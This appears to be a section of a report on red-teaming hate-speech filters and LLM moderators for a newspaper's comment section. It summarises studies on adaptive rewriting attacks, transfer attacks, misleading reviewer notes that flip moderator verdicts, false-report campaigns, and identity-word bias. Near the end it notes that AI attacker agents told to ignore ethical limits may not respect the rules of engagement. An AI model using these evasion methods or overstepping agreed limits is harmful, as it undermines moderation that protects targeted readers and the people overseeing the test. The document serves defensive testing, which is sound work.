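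For the published results, an attempt counts as a success if the moderator passes it and *cₓ* is at least 0.5, which requires a rating of 3 or more. Suppose a cluster has four posts. The moderator passes three rewrites, rated 5, 3 and 2, and blocks the fourth. The score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0) / 4, or about 0.44. The success rate is 50%, because the rewrite rated 2 is too hard to understand. Counting every rewrite the moderator passed would give 75%.

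Jian and colleagues tested 13 moderators: seven large models that were among the best available, plus three small ones in two versions each. The table gives the results for the large models. The first column of figures is the share of posts each moderator missed before any rewriting.

| Moderator | Missed without rewriting | Success after 12 rounds | Success on abusive posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% | 46.8% |
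| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% | 57.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% | 48.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% | 62.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% | 71.1% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% | 78.6% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% | 62.5% |

The average success rate of 80.3% is more than twice the share of unrewritten posts that the moderators missed. Success usually rose quickly in the first few rounds and then levelled off, so allowing a user even a few retries could remove much of the protection.

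The starting figure of 38.4% is high partly because all the posts had already escaped one moderation system. A random sample of harmful posts would include many that are easier to catch. The results are therefore better evidence of how much adaptation helps attackers (a rise of 42 points, to 80.3%) than of how much harmful content gets past these models in practice.

Abusive posts were the hardest for the attacker. This category is the closest to hate speech, since the instructions for moderators list discriminatory language alongside profanity, personal attacks and curses. But the researchers give no separate figure for attacks on protected groups. They report the share missed without rewriting only for all five categories combined, so it isn't clear how much of the 62.5% came from adaptation.

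### Extra safety training

Jian and colleagues tested the small models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, as released and again after training each one on 5,000 labelled posts from a real moderation platform, half of them harmful. The training lowered the attacker's success against Qwen3-4B from 92.2% to 89.1%. Against Qwen3-8B the rate barely changed, from 91.2% to 91.4%, and against DeepSeek-V2-Lite it rose from 90.6% to 92.5%. On abusive posts, the largest improvement was about four points.

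Repeating the attack on 20 clusters typically changed the results for the untrained versions by less than a point. The improvement in Qwen3-4B may therefore be real, but the model still fails as a moderator 89% of the time.

This result doesn't contradict the gains from retraining in the human experiments, because the 5,000 posts were ordinary moderation cases, whereas Dinan, Vidgen and their colleagues retrained their classifiers on the attacks themselves. Jian and colleagues did not train a moderator on the output of their own loop. *Yuvion LLM* (2026), from the same group at Alibaba, describes a safety model whose training data takes hostile rewriting into account. The model reportedly outperforms general models and specialised safety models under adversarial conditions, but it was not among the 13 moderators in EvoHarmBench.

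### From the benchmark to a live platform

All the posts were in Chinese, and the researchers chose Chinese platforms partly because evasive rewriting is especially rich there. They expect the same problem in other languages, and the English and German experiments support this. But the percentages may be quite different, so a newspaper can't conclude that four out of five hateful comments will get past its filter.

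It is also uncertain how often the rewrites kept their harmful meaning. A language model judged this, and it could see the original post, which ordinary readers can't. In a human check, about 84% of the rewrites the model had counted as successes still conveyed the harmful intent.

The attack's success depends heavily on which model the attacker uses. Jian and colleagues repeated the attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro with two other models doing the rewriting, comparing and reflecting. Overall success fell from 73.0% to 39.9% with Qwen3-32B and to 12.3% with GPT-5.5. On abusive posts, it fell from 48.3% to 24.0% with Qwen3-32B and to 1.2% with GPT-5.5, which mostly refused, gave warnings or wrote harmless versions. Qwen3-32B's overall rate is barely above the 37.1% of unchanged posts that Gemini missed. Some of the difference could come from stricter ratings, because the comparison model changed as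 well. A real attacker would choose the most helpful model they could find, so the lower figures are only mildly reassuring.

The researchers instructed every moderator to pass a post when the evidence was insufficient. A stricter instruction would probably have stopped more attacks but also blocked more innocent posts. The researchers did not measure false positives.

The program also had far better access than the harasser. It read the moderator's reasons, while he sees only a rejection. An average cluster has about 22 posts, so 12 rounds require more than 260 verdicts. Nobody limited the attempts or closed an account, though commercial comment sections can do both. Simon's *OpenWeb tests the impact of “nudges” in online discussions* describes a system that warned people whose comments seemed to break the rules and gave them one chance to rewrite. Publishers could suspend users who repeatedly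 tried to post a rejected comment.

Limits like these would stop a crude copy of the EvoHarmBench attack, but an attacker could practise on another model first. Jian and colleagues took 1,000 final rewrites developed against each of three moderators and submitted them unchanged to the other two. Between 48.7% and 55.4% succeeded, roughly 14 to 21 percentage points more than the same moderators missed without rewriting. A patient harasser could therefore run hundreds of attempts against a model he has access to and send the newspaper only the finished comment, from a single account with a clean record.

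Most users don't rework their comments to get past a classifier. In OpenWeb's 2020 experiment, which covered about 400,000 comments, 34% of the users who saw a warning edited their comment, 36% posted it unchanged and 12% gave up. The remaining 18% tested the system by posting again, for example after refreshing the page. Just over half of those who edited produced a version that the system no longer rejected automatically, some by removing the offensive part and others by disguising it. *Quality on the Open Web is on the Rise Thanks to “Nudges”* reports similar figures for 1.9 million warned comments in January 2021, except that 21% of users gave up. These are a company's figures about its own product, and they mostly concern rudeness, but they suggest that an adaptive test represents a determined minority of users.

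That minority may now find it easier to persist. For *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 43 online safety specialists, including experts on hate and harassment. The participants expected generative AI to help attackers outpace existing defences at first and to strengthen those defences later. EvoHarmBench shows that the first half of this forecast is technically plausible.

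For the newspaper, a realistic version of the loop would give the attacker only the feedback and the number of attempts that the website gives its users. The red team could run it once with an attacker who starts from nothing and once with one who has already practised on another model. It should report the success rate after each attempt, because a filter that fails on the second try needs more urgent work than one that fails on the twelfth.

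## Using the detector against innocent speakers

So far the harasser has tried to keep his own comments up. He could also try to get the columnist's comments taken down, which requires the filter to flag something harmless.

### Words that name a group

Fortune (2017) reported that Perspective gave "I am a gay black woman" a toxicity score of 87% and "I am a man" a very low score. Slides from Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that built Perspective, show a score of 0.82 for an announcement that a gay and lesbian film festival starts today. A site using the comment plugin's default threshold of 0.8 would have rejected the announcement.

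Jigsaw had found the fault in its own early models. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) traced it to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If the training data had about the same share of toxic comments as a test set from the same source (9.6%), roughly 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (3% × 9.6% ÷ 0.5%). The model had learned a real association between the word and toxicity in its data, but that association was useless for judging a comment in which a man mentions that he is gay.

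For the repair, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used such words harmlessly. They then tested the model on 77,000 constructed sentences and measured how unevenly it treated the words:

Unevenness = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

Here FPR is the share of all harmless sentences that the model flags, FPRₜ is the same share for sentences containing the word *t*, and the sum runs over all the words. The repair cut this figure by 29% and barely changed performance on ordinary comments, but most of the unevenness remained. Adding the same number of random passages instead raised the figure by 5%.

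An ordinary accuracy test had missed the problem. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, users found the false alarms even though the model had done well on its test data and Jigsaw had checked the human labels. A test set drawn from the same comments as the training data has the same imbalance, so a model that tends to flag comments for containing the word "gay" can still score well on it.

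An attacker can exploit this without writing anything hateful. For example, he can ask a gay reader about his marriage in the comments under an article about weddings. The filter rejects the reader's answer because of the words it contains, so other readers see only the question.

### An audit of five services

Commercial services still had this weakness in 2024, when Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent about five million queries to five of them for *Lost in Moderation* (2025). The table shows the results on two of the four datasets. Civil Comments contains fairly long comments by real people, while ToxiGen contains mostly machine-written texts in which any hate is implicit. Half of the texts in each dataset were hateful.

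| Service | Civil Comments, harmless flagged | Civil Comments, hateful missed | ToxiGen, harmless flagged | ToxiGen, hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

OpenAI's published accuracy on ToxiGen, 70.3%, implies that its detector missed about 54% of the hateful texts, not 33.2%, so one of these figures is probably wrong.

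Google's general-purpose service, which is separate from Perspective, missed almost no hate in Civil Comments because it flagged most of the comments. With the same error rates on the site with a million comments, it would flag about 578,000 harmless comments to catch 9,820 hateful ones.

Hartmann and colleagues isolated the effect of identity words by swapping them for words naming the majority group and leaving the rest of each sentence unchanged. Sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than their counterparts, enough to push many borderline comments over a threshold. But most services gave sentences about Latino people slightly lower scores than the same sentences about white people. OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall.

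Two of the researchers also sorted 928 false alarms by apparent cause. Neutral sentences that mentioned a group ranged from 6% of Perspective's false alarms to 27% of Microsoft's. Counterspeech, which answers or condemns hate, accounted for 6% to 9% of a service's false alarms, and dialect for 1% to 7%. Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use for themselves, accounted for up to 10%. These percentages depend on what the datasets contain, so a red team can't use them to estimate how likely the filter is to flag a particular reclaimed slur. The researchers judged 2% to 13% of the supposed false alarms to be hateful.

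A better measure for a red team is how much more often the filter flags harmless text about one group than harmless text in general. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024) uses a measure of this kind to audit five services.

Perspective closes at the end of 2026, but some of its mistakes will outlast it. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) points out that AI companies, including Google, used Perspective to remove toxic text from their language models' training data. Because Perspective flagged too much African-American English and too many posts about LGBT people, the filtering removed a disproportionate amount of both. An LLM moderator trained on the remaining text may understand these speakers less well.

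### False reports

An attacker may be able to silence a rival even when the filter makes no mistake. On the newspaper's site, three reports are enough to hide a comment. Three friends can report a harmless comment after the moderators go home and keep it hidden until morning, when the discussion has probably moved on.

If attackers report 200 harmless comments, moderators have to check them all and take longer to reach real abuse. *Security and Privacy*, a textbook chapter, describes a similar attack in which malicious users upload so many images that a moderation service falls behind.

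The damage lasts longer if the newspaper trains its next filter on readers' reports. Suppose the training data contains 200 comments about a local mosque, 20 of them abusive. If a campaign gets 60 of the harmless ones labelled as abuse, the share labelled abusive rises from 10% to 40%. The new filter may then flag harmless comments because they contain the word "mosque", much as Jigsaw's early models did with "gay".

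Attackers already try to get innocent speakers flagged. *Attacks against machine learning*, a 2018 post by the head of Google's anti-abuse research, describes "feedback weaponization", in which people misuse feedback tools to get good content classed as abusive, for example to hurt a competitor or take revenge. It is unclear how often they succeed.

Websites that train a detector together also risk having a participant make it worse. The Fediverse is a network of independently run social media servers, each with its own rules. *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse* (2025) presents a system that lets servers with similar rules train moderation models jointly. The models got worse when servers with opposing rules took part. The researchers had made the rules unrealistically extreme for this test, but they note that someone could join with opposing rules on purpose.

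The newspaper can remove much of the danger by training the detector only on moderators' decisions, not on raw reports. A red team can check this on a private copy of the site by filing false reports and counting how many wrong labels reach the training data.

### Arguing with an LLM moderator

Some platforms let human reviewers comment on an LLM moderator's verdict and then have the model decide again. This helps correct mistakes, but a dishonest reviewer can also use it to overturn a correct verdict. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, tested two such attacks. "Whitewashing" gets the model to relabel hateful text as normal, and "smearing" gets it to relabel normal text as hateful.

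The attacker needs more access than the newspaper's harasser has. He might be a moderator with a grudge or someone who has stolen a moderator's password. An ordinary reader could try something similar only if the site gives the model the explanations that people write in reports or appeals.

The experiment had three steps:

1. The model labelled a text as hateful or normal.
2. The researchers gave it a made-up reviewer's note that supported the wrong label.
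3. The model saw the text, its own first answer and the note, and labelled the text again.

Some notes simply disagreed. Others changed the rule for what counts as hateful, gave an explanation tailored to the text, or did both. Linguists wrote the rules, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 drafted the explanations, which people then checked. The texts came from two collections of English posts. The table shows how many texts from one of these, the Social Bias Inference Corpus, each model labelled correctly before and after a note with both a changed rule and an explanation.

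| Model | Hateful texts | Normal texts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 78% → 56% | 90% → 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 89% → 64% | 80% → 39% |
| Claude 4.5 | 83% → 34% | 89% → 41% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 65% → 60% | 91% → 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85% → 38% | 67% → 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% → 1% | 71% → 8% |

Gemma lost 61 points on normal texts but only five on hateful ones, so a team that tested only whitewashing would overestimate its resistance to these notes. Gemini and Qwen were also easier to turn against harmless speakers, as was GPT-5.1 on the other collection, while Llama was more vulnerable to whitewashing. Accuracy before the attack was a poor guide to robustness. When the note merely disagreed, GPT-5.1's overall accuracy fell from 84% to 81%, while Claude 4.5's fell from 86% to 42%.

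As a control, Lu and colleagues gave Qwen and Gemma notes that supported the correct label. These raised accuracy by about 15 points on average, while the misleading notes lowered it by about 26, so the models were following the notes and weren't just confused by an extra message. This makes the problem harder to fix, because a model that ignored its reviewers would lose the benefit of honest corrections. An LLM moderator is supposed to apply the rule it is given, so part of the blame belongs to a platform that lets a reviewer's note change that rule.

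In another control, the model received a misleading note and then a neutral request to reconsider. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell by a further amount of between 9% and 14% after the neutral request, compared with about 18% when the second message contained a new misleading argument. Much of the harm in the second round may therefore have come simply from asking again.

The researchers tried three defences on Qwen and Gemma, and none restored the original accuracy. In one, they placed a second note, supporting the correct label, before the misleading one. Qwen's accuracy on the first collection rose from 22% to 54%, but only because it called nearly everything hateful. It labelled 99.8% of hateful texts correctly but only 7.6% of normal ones. A program that flagged every text would have scored 50%. A real platform also wouldn't know which note was right.

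The other two defences were follow-up instructions. Telling the model to set the reviewer's opinion aside raised Qwen's accuracy to 44%, still far below its 76% before the attack. Asking it to check its label again helped less, and neither instruction raised Gemma's accuracy by as much as three points.

Newer models have replaced the leading ones in this study and may resist attacks better. A platform would have to test its own moderator in both directions to find out.

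### Searching for dissent

The official who wants a list of government critics could demand the newspaper's log or take over the detector. An LLM moderator is easy to repurpose, because whoever controls its written policy can replace "attacks on a religion" with "criticism of the ministry" and run the moderator on years of old posts. To repurpose a trained classifier, he would first need thousands of labelled examples of criticism.

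Suppressing a minority can take even less work if the detector is already oversensitive. In the 2024 audit, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, although half of them were harmless. A website owner who wanted to remove Jewish topics could use such a detector unchanged and describe the result as protection from hate.

In *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) call this kind of reuse "dual use", which they define as the malicious reuse of technology or research developed without harmful intent. The definition excludes unintended harms, such as those caused by a filter that handles dialect badly. It also excludes "sanction", their term for harm that those in power see as justified, such as a government penalty for breaking a rule. Excluding sanction is a problem in the official's case, because a government that bans criticism would say that its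 arrests enforce the law.

Kaffee and colleagues surveyed people who work on language technology between April and June 2022. Of 256 participants, 48 completed the questionnaire. Of those 48, 77% considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. When asked what they did to prevent misuse, 31.8% said they did nothing, and 22.7% said they chose tasks that seemed hard to misuse. The dangers they mentioned most often included surveillance and the oppression of marginalised groups. The sample was small and mostly European and North American. Respondents were also probably more interested in misuse than the field as a whole, so the share of researchers who do nothing could well be higher. They described misuse they feared, which may differ from what anyone has done with their work.

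Kaffee and colleagues used the answers to build a checklist of eight questions for researchers planning and publishing their work. The first is whether they have stated the intended use. The next four are whether anyone could use the work for surveillance, for military purposes, to harm or oppress people, or to manipulate them. The last three are whether the researchers used available resources to limit misuse, whether their institution trained them in the subject, and whether an ethics board approved the work.

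One objection to checklists is that ticking boxes changes little. Kaffee and colleagues cite critics who argue that checklists also move responsibility away from the people who make the software. The survey partly supports the objection, since most respondents already thought dual use mattered and many still did nothing about it. Kaffee and colleagues reply that a checklist is only a starting point, useful mainly to people who have never considered the subject. They add that in medicine, simple checklists reduce mistakes by making sure busy specialists take the minimum necessary steps.

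The medical comparison isn't very convincing. A surgical team that notices a missed step can do it right away, but a researcher who answers "yes" to the surveillance question doesn't have to do anything. The answer is always "yes" for a hate-speech detector, so it can't be used to tell a dangerous project from a safe one. Kaffee and colleagues also don't test whether their checklist prevents misuse.

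It could still help a red team if every "yes" led to a task assigned to a named person. At the newspaper, a "yes" to the surveillance question might mean that an engineer has to delete old log entries, and a "yes" to the oppression question might mean that the editor has to decide who may change the moderator's policy.

### Catching more hate by flagging more people

Lowering the threshold to catch disguised abuse makes most of these harms worse. In 2018, Gröndahl and colleagues altered nine abusive sentences so that Perspective scored them at 0.37 or less. A threshold low enough to catch them would come close to catching harmless comments too. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as “toxic”*, Perspective gave "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" a score of 0.32. With "French man" in place of "Black woman", the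 score was 0.03. The two tests may have used different versions of Perspective, but they show how close the scores of disguised abuse and an innocent remark can be.

The next table uses the earlier example of a site with a million comments, 1% of them hateful. The middle row shows the original filter's results, and the other two rows show invented but plausible results of moving its threshold.

| Threshold | Hateful caught | Hateful missed | Harmless flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
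|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 8,000 (80%) | 2,000 | 4,950 (0.5%) | 62% |
| Original | 9,000 (90%) | 1,000 | 19,800 (2%) | 31% |
| Lower | 9,500 (95%) | 500 | 49,500 (5%) | 16% |

Moving from the original threshold to the lower one catches 500 more hateful comments and flags 29,700 more harmless ones, or about 59 for each extra hateful comment caught. Moving from the higher threshold to the original flags about 15 more harmless comments for each extra hateful one caught.

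These mistakes affect some groups more than others. Suppose 5% of the harmless comments mention a minority, and the filter flags them five times as often as the rest. It flags about one in twelve of these comments at the original threshold and about one in five at the lower one. Many of the people the stricter filter is meant to protect would then find it hard to use the comment section.

Becker and colleagues may have run into this when they repeated the HateBench study. For each detector, they chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score across all groups. On texts about gay people, Perspective then flagged 87 hateful texts and 508 harmless ones, so 85% of its flags were wrong. One of the harmless texts said that gay people are awesome. The original study's results did not show this problem, which Becker and colleagues blame on their own thresholds.

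The explanation doesn't fit all the results, although a threshold that works well on average can work badly for one group. The detector whose threshold fell most was the only one without the problem. The replication also generated only 486 texts per group, yet Perspective flagged 595, so some of the texts must have come from another source, perhaps the human-written comments that the researchers used for comparison.

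Critics of platforms have good reasons to ask for stricter detection. CyberWell, a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, told the Oversight Board in October 2026 that coded language, humour and disclaimers can make hateful posts look harmless. But lowering the threshold is a poor remedy, because a detector that doesn't recognise a code may give the post a very low score, and the threshold would have to fall a long way to catch it.

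A better detector can miss less hate and also flag fewer harmless comments, as Amazon's service did compared with Microsoft's on Civil Comments. The newspaper should therefore compare detectors before it debates thresholds.

A platform could also let readers choose their own filter settings. For *Take the Power Back* (Luther, Heuer and colleagues, 2026), 40 activists in Germany who had experienced hate speech rated and ranked possible filters for their own Instagram accounts. They particularly wanted control over conversations and over feeds chosen by an algorithm, and valued being able to see and undo what a filter had done. With such a filter, the columnist could choose a strict setting for herself. A harmless comment that it wrongly hid from her would stay visible to everyone else, but so would the abuse it hid.

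## Setting the scope: people, access and instructions

Before testing starts, the newspaper determines much of what its red team will find by choosing the target, the team, the testers' access and time, their instructions, the rules of engagement and what counts as a finding. If it asks the team only to get abuse past the filter, for example, the team is unlikely to discover that the filter also rejects a gay reader's remark about his marriage.

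### The model or the whole product

The narrowest target is the model that scores the comments. Testing it alone is quick, and the team can easily trace a failure to its cause. But the team would not discover that three friends can hide a rival's comment by falsely reporting it. To find that problem, the team needs a copy of the whole comment section, with its reporting button, time limits and moderators' queue.

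Even then, some decisions are hard to undo. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues drew on 26 interviews and observations of three public red-teaming events to find that most exercises on generative AI follow four steps: the organisers assemble a group, give it access to the system, invite it to draw out bad behaviour, and analyse the results. By that point the company has already built the system, so members of the public can criticise it but have little say in its design. Readers in the newspaper's exercise might show that three reports are too few to justify hiding a comment, but if the newspaper had shown them the rule earlier, they could have objected before anyone wrote the code.

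### Access, time and rules of engagement

A tester with one free account sees only what a lone harasser would see. A tester who can also see the filter's scores, code and training data may spot weaknesses that no outsider would find in a week. More access usually leads to more findings, but it makes the success rate a poorer estimate of what a lone harasser could do, so the team should report results for each level of access separately.

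In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) show how widely red-teaming instructions vary. They reviewed 228 earlier exercises and attack methods, 38 relying on people and 190 automated, and compared the instructions on thirteen dimensions: specificity of the risk area, length, examples, definitions of harm, testers' expertise, the target and how testers access it, permitted conduct, testers' role, evaluation of results, report format, limits on time and queries, whether testers work simultaneously, and incentives.

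Time limits for human testers ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks. Some automated attacks had a fixed query budget, such as 20 for a program called PAIR. Others continued until they succeeded or stopped improving. A limit of 20 queries would have cut short many of the character and word attacks in HateBench. Two teams could therefore report very different success rates for the same attack on the same detector if their query budgets differed. The budget should come from the threat model, which for the newspaper's lone harasser means 20 attempts.

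One exercise for security professionals banned destructive actions, such as deleting data, but asked testers to document whether they could have carried them out. The newspaper could adopt the same rule, so that a tester who finds a way to overload the moderators' queue would document the method without using it.

Instructions for people often set limits like this, but instructions for AI agents commonly tell the agent to ignore legal and ethical limits, perhaps because it would otherwise refuse the task. Such an agent may not respect the rules of engagement, so the newspaper should make sure that the agent can reach only the private copy of the site.

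### What counts as a finding

The team also has to agree on what it is looking for. Of the 22 practitioners Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, 20 treated red teaming as a search for successful attacks in an enormous space of possible prompts. They cared about coverage, variety and success rate. The other two treated it as a classification task, in which people label harmful texts in advance and measure performance with scores such as F1.

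A hate-speech team needs both approaches. A single published slur shows that a weakness exists, but the newspaper can't tell how urgent it is until someone measures how often the trick works and how many harmless comments a fix would block.

Nineteen of the 22 practitioners tested only single messages. That would be a poor choice for a comment section, where the meaning of a reply often depends on the comment it answers. The newspaper should define a finding as a comment together with its thread.

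### The same attacker with different instructions

Feffer and colleagues measured how much instructions matter by giving the same attacker different ones. They started with five real sets of instructions for human testers, including ones from Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of precision, which produced 45 versions. For physical harm, the broadest version named only "physical harm", the middle one named loss of life, and the most precise one added a specific dangerous request.

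A small language model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attack prompts for each version, and PAIR refined them. The researchers ran 22,500 attacks with these prompts on five target models and got usable results from 20,812. Gemini 3.8 Flash rated the responses from 1 to 10, and a rating of 6 or more counted as a successful attack. The table shows the success rates.

| Kind of harm | Broad | More precise | With a specific example of the risk |
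|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical harm | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological harm | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

The broadest instructions did best overall, and the middle level did worst. The most precise instructions did better than the middle level only because of their results on psychological harm.

Refusals probably explain part of this pattern. On GLM-5.2, a heavily guarded model, attacks involving physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time with the broad instructions but 5.1% when the instructions named loss of life. A trained hate-speech classifier doesn't refuse requests, so this effect shouldn't apply to it. Narrow instructions could still lead a team to overlook other weaknesses.

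Including examples in the instructions seemed to raise the attack success rate (21.7%, compared with 14.4% without them), while including explicit definitions of harm seemed to lower it (15.1%, compared with 18.7% without them). Attacks succeeded more often with short and long instructions (18.0% and 19.2%) than with medium-length ones (14.9%).

These last comparisons are much weaker evidence than the figures for precision. The researchers assigned the kind of harm and the level of precision, but a version had examples or definitions only if the original instructions did. Two of the five originals had examples (Anthropic's and the UK institute's), and two had definitions (Meta's and the UK institute's). If each original accounts for about the same number of attacks, the averages imply that attacks under Anthropic's instructions had a success rate roughly 13 percentage points higher than those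 under Meta's. That gap could explain much of both results, and it may have had causes other than examples or definitions. Under Meta's instructions, for instance, testers had to avoid clearly offensive words and keep each message to 30 words.

Feffer and colleagues also estimated how much the kind of harm tested and the target model affect the results. Changing the kind of harm moved the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, and changing the target model moved them by about 1.31. Those factors would raise a success rate of 17% to about 20% and 21% respectively. A low success rate may therefore reflect the choice of harm almost as much as the choice of model. Neither effect is large, though, and the statistical analysis explained only about 10% of the variation in results, even with the target model, the kind of harm and the original instructions included.

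The attackers were language models, and people might respond to instructions differently. The number of attacks also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because there were only 45 versions of the instructions, and attacks that start from the same version probably tend to succeed or fail together. However, the main patterns held when the researchers repeated the experiment with a leading commercial model, both as the attacker and as a target.

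Despite these doubts, it would be useful for the newspaper to give its testers both broad and precise instructions, include some examples, and publish the wording alongside the results. This would cost almost nothing. The judges most need the full definition of hate speech, so that their verdicts are consistent. The testers can probably work from a shorter version.

### Staff, outside experts and crowdworkers

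The newspaper's moderators know which insults its readers use, and its engineers know how the filter works, but a small staff can't know every language or community. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* gives this limit as the reason for the External Red Team Alliance, which the company announced in July 2026. Microsoft has made gifts to 18 university labs on six continents and is building a network of outside specialists who can join its tests.

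The University of Washington received a $25,000 gift (Pistorius, 2026, *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI*). The gifts have no conditions, which protects the labs' independence but also means they don't have to test anything Microsoft makes. The network of specialists could affect Microsoft's products more directly, but the announcement gives no details of what access they will have or whether they may publish what they find.

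Experts can be expensive. Feffer and colleagues list one exercise that paid security professionals $2,000 for ten hours' work. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a much cheaper early exercise at Anthropic. Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, paid them at or above California's minimum wage of $15 an hour, and asked them to "make the AI behave badly". The crowdworkers saw two responses to each message and chose the more harmful one, which gave them twice as many chances to find a failure as an ordinary user.

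A large red team can still leave obvious gaps. Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks, but roughly 50 people made about 80% of them. Some reused a template that asked for insults about one group after another, which let them finish more paid tasks but taught the researchers little. Nobody tried to get the models to write harmful code, although the models' training data included Python. The instructions hadn't mentioned code, because the researchers wanted to leave room for creativity. In their own informal tests, the researchers also found successful role-play attacks that were missing from the crowdworkers' data.

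In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tried to close such gaps by giving each tester a computer-generated assignment. It specified which rule the chatbot should break, how aggressive the tester should be and what kind of ordinary use to imitate. For hate speech and stereotypes, it also named a group to target. The testers chose the topic themselves. With these assignments, 225 people produced 8,360 conversations, spread fairly evenly over the intended groups.

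The newspaper could do the same with a list of groups, types of attack and article topics. The list would need to stay short, because every new group or topic leaves fewer attempts for each combination. Weidinger and colleagues limited their assignments to race and gender partly for this reason.

### Members of the targeted groups

People who have faced a particular kind of abuse may know its coded and politely worded forms better than anyone else, which seems a good reason to recruit them as attackers. However, there is only limited evidence that they succeed more often than other attackers.

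In the STAR study, Weidinger and colleagues had members of a group carry out half the attacks against that group and outsiders carry out the other half. They found no significant difference between the success rates of members and outsiders. Members may still have thought of different attacks than outsiders did, which a success rate would not show.

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, whom many employers and others look down on. This prejudice is about education, so it falls outside most definitions of hate speech. The participants spent 45 minutes trying to get chatbots to express it, often with scenarios from their own lives. One participant, who worked as a tutor, asked the chatbot to play a parent gossiping about a tutor from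 a regional university.

Participants made 82 attempts and rated 52 as successful, 14 as ambiguous and 16 as failures. Those more sensitive to bias succeeded more often, but each person judged their own attempts, so they may simply have counted more answers as harmful. The study also had no outsiders for comparison.

There is a stronger case for having members of a targeted group judge the chatbot's responses. In the STAR study, annotators from the group concerned said the chatbot had broken the hate-speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for outsiders. They were more likely to object when the chatbot referred to the group indirectly or used a "positive" stereotype, while outsiders objected more often when it failed to challenge a user's hateful remark. For stereotypes in general, the gap was only three percentage points and could have been due to chance.

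A team could therefore change its reported failure rate by about nine points just by hiring different judges. Weidinger and colleagues consider the group's own view more legitimate on this question. That is reasonable when the issue is whether a remark insults the group, though members also disagree with one another. In the study, two annotators rated each conversation and explained their ratings. If the ratings differed by at least two steps on the four-point scale, a third person read the explanations and gave another rating.

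### The strain of reading and writing hate

Ganguli and colleagues warned their crowdworkers about offensive content and let them choose topics they could tolerate. Other workers later reviewed some of the conversations. These reviewers could preview the harmful text and skip it, and they had a shared chat channel and regular wellbeing surveys. Both groups generally said they enjoyed the work.

The answers to the wellbeing survey are only mildly reassuring. The survey was optional, and people who disliked the work may have left before answering. Of the 115 attackers who completed a demographic survey, 94 were white and 94 were straight, so they were probably not the targets of much of the racist or homophobic abuse they drew out.

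Kim and colleagues measured their participants' feelings before and after the task. Distress and negative emotions rose sharply, and participants became more conscious of the stigma attached to their group. Their regard for the group fell, though the drop was barely significant, and their personal self-esteem did not change significantly. The researchers were worried enough by the reactions of five of the 20 participants to recommend follow-up support. These five described feeling hurt, ashamed or drained, and one had a pounding heartbeat.

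Yet 14 of the 20 said 45 minutes was too short, and many valued the chance to protect others, so enthusiasm for the work is poor evidence that the work is harmless.

The researchers excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, promised full pay to anyone who stopped early, and watched for distress during the session. Afterwards they provided a breathing exercise, a debriefing and information about free counselling. They took the second set of measurements before the breathing exercise and debriefing, so the study doesn't show how much these helped or how long the distress lasted. It also doesn't separate the pain of reading insults about one's own group from the strain of a difficult task.

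Automating attacks means that people write fewer of them, but people still have to read some of the results. When Feffer and colleagues checked the results of their automated attacks, they had to read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm. Someone at the newspaper will also have to read whatever gets past the filter.

This suggests that the newspaper should ask members of targeted groups mainly to judge comments, where their contribution is clearest, and should not expect them to write abuse about themselves. Anyone who wants to attack the filter should still be able to volunteer.

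### Permission and legal exposure

Outside testers may also take legal risks. Feffer and colleagues emailed several AI companies for permission to attack their closed models. None replied, so the researchers left those models out. The only closed models in their study came from one company, which had authorised their access. The licences of various open models also ruled out such tests.

A tester without permission could lose their account, be sued for breaking the terms of service or, in some countries, be prosecuted for unauthorised access. Written permission from the newspaper removes much of this risk, but only for systems the newspaper controls. If its filter sends comments to another company's model, the testers may need that company's permission too.

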